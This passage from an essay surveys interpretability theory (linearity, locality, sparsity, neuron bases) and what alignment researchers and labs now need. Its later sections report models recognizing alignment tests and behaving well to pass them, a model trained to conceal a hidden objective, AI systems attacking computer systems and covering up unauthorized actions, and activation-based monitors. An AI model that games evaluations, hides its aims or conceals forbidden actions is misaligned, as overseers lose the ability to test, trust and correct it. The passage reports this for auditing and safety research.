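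**Linearity** is the assumption that features correspond to directions in a model's activations. Theorists have made the most progress on this assumption, at least for word embeddings, where word counts determine whether a concept gets its own direction, like gender, or a circle, like the time of year. Researchers can therefore check the condition for linearity by counting words. Nobody has derived such a condition for transformers, although the work on belief states suggests that training favours linear encodings.

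**Locality** means that a feature or circuit occupies an identifiable part of the network. Mean-field theory suggests that single neurons are the wrong place to look for features and circuits, and that whether attention heads specialize depends on which limit is taken. The theory gives no way to determine which limit describes a given mechanism in a frontier model.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons in language models rarely add two unrelated concepts to the activations at once. Facts, by contrast, are spread across many neurons. Locality therefore seems to hold for only some kinds of content, and none of the limits predicts which.

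**Sparsity** is the assumption that each feature is active, or matters, on only a small fraction of inputs. The toy model of superposition starts from this assumption and derives its consequences, so it does not explain why features would be sparse. Simon and colleagues ask whether sparse features arise because training minimizes some measure of complexity, but leave the question open.

Researchers now dispute even the toy model's best-known application. Its explanation of why single neurons seem to respond to unrelated things led many researchers to study sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the explanation was wrong. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the circuit that first illustrated superposition, in the image network InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in that network's last layer made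 sense to the researchers who first studied it. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the network's size and training data unchanged, 99 to 100 percent of the last-layer neurons made sense.

Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of "neuron poles" (apparently the positive and negative sides of each neuron) have one main function, and another 7 percent have two related ones. Many neurons that seem to have jumbled meanings started with one meaning and extended to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself". Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) likewise find in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable.

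Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and its percentages depend on what counts as one job. The essay is about neurons, while the clearest evidence for superposition is about the activations that pass between layers, so Cammarata's hypothesis and superposition could both be right. But if Cammarata is right about neurons, many researchers lost a lot of time following the most influential idea that interpretability has taken from a solvable model.

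**Compositionality** means that complex representations are built from simpler, separate parts. The best theoretical case for it is again the work on belief states, where a small transformer represented independent processes separately. Independence is a plausible condition for separate representations, but the parts of a sentence depend on one another, and nobody has shown how far the result extends to natural text.

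### What alignment researchers need to know

Alignment researchers try to ensure that an AI system has the aims its developers intend, and they usually need facts about one particular model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives an example. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour fell unexpectedly to 0 percent. The model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well to pass them. Researchers found a direction in its activations that corresponded to this awareness. Subtracting it only partly removed the effect, raising the rate of bad behaviour to about 8 percent.

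A theory of typical networks might have suggested that a model would learn to recognize tests, because tests share features. But the researchers needed to know that this particular model recognized them, where it encoded that information, and how its behaviour would change without it.

Hidden aims pose a similar problem. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of papers from March 2025, describes an exercise in which teams searched for an objective that researchers had trained a model to conceal. A team that could only converse with the model failed to find the objective. Researchers later compared eight auditing techniques and found that analysing the training data and examining the latents of a sparse autoencoder were the most effective. The exercise was artificial, and the way researchers planted the objective made its origin easier to trace than in an ordinary model. Still, the techniques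 that worked best relied on details specific to this model and its data.

Rare behaviour also barely affects averages. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation in 100,000. A test of 1,000 conversations would miss this 99 percent of the time, but a billion conversations would include about 10,000 cases. A theory that predicted the model's average behaviour to within a hundredth of a percent would still be too coarse to detect the dangerous behaviour.

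A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* compares a model's loss to the behavior of a gas, and a hidden aim to the load at which a piece of metal breaks. Almost any substance behaves like a gas under the right conditions, whatever its molecules are like, but the breaking load can depend on the details of the particular piece. Physics is still useful in the second case. Engineers can use a good theory of fracture to calculate how long a crack has to be before it becomes dangerous, but they still need someone to inspect the part and measure the crack.

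The theory comes closest to meeting these needs in post-training. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the original model. The comparison helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden, and it showed that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. This fits the kernel studies of fine-tuning, which suggest that a model mostly amplifies features it already has. The agreement is encouraging because the two groups of researchers used different methods. But the kernel studies don't predict which features a given training run will amplify, which an auditor needs to know. Shone and Dunlap also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and a developer who looked only at the model's answers would miss the difference.

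### What the laboratories now prioritize

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year, the team has moved towards research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey gives practical reasons. Developers have relied on reading what a model writes while it reasons, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, solves problems this way much better than earlier Claude models. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and people investigating such incidents need to know what the model was "thinking". Fully explaining a model's mechanisms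 has proved difficult, but translating its activations into text works well enough that Anthropic bases some of its monitors on it. Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

One such tool owes little to physics-style theory. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* describes training two copies of a language model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction, yet the descriptions are mostly readable and grow more informative as training continues. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used the tool to find cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. They checked these findings with independent methods.

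Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment.

These decisions are only indirect evidence about physics-style theory, since both teams were turning away from complete mechanistic explanations, not from learning mechanics. They also reflect urgency as much as scientific judgement. But they lengthen one proposed route from the theory to practical use. Simon and colleagues hope to give interpretability a theoretical foundation, and expect theorists to solve their open problems within about a decade. Teams that plan 6 to 18 months ahead will not wait for that foundation, and some of their best tools work without it.

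Lindsey's list does leave room for a theory of learning, which should help because the team still does basic research on generalization and wants to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. Ren and Sutherland's formula already estimates how one training step on one example changes a model's other answers. Extending it to a long run of reinforcement learning, and to answers that nobody thought to check, would give alignment researchers a forecast of training's effects that they currently lack.
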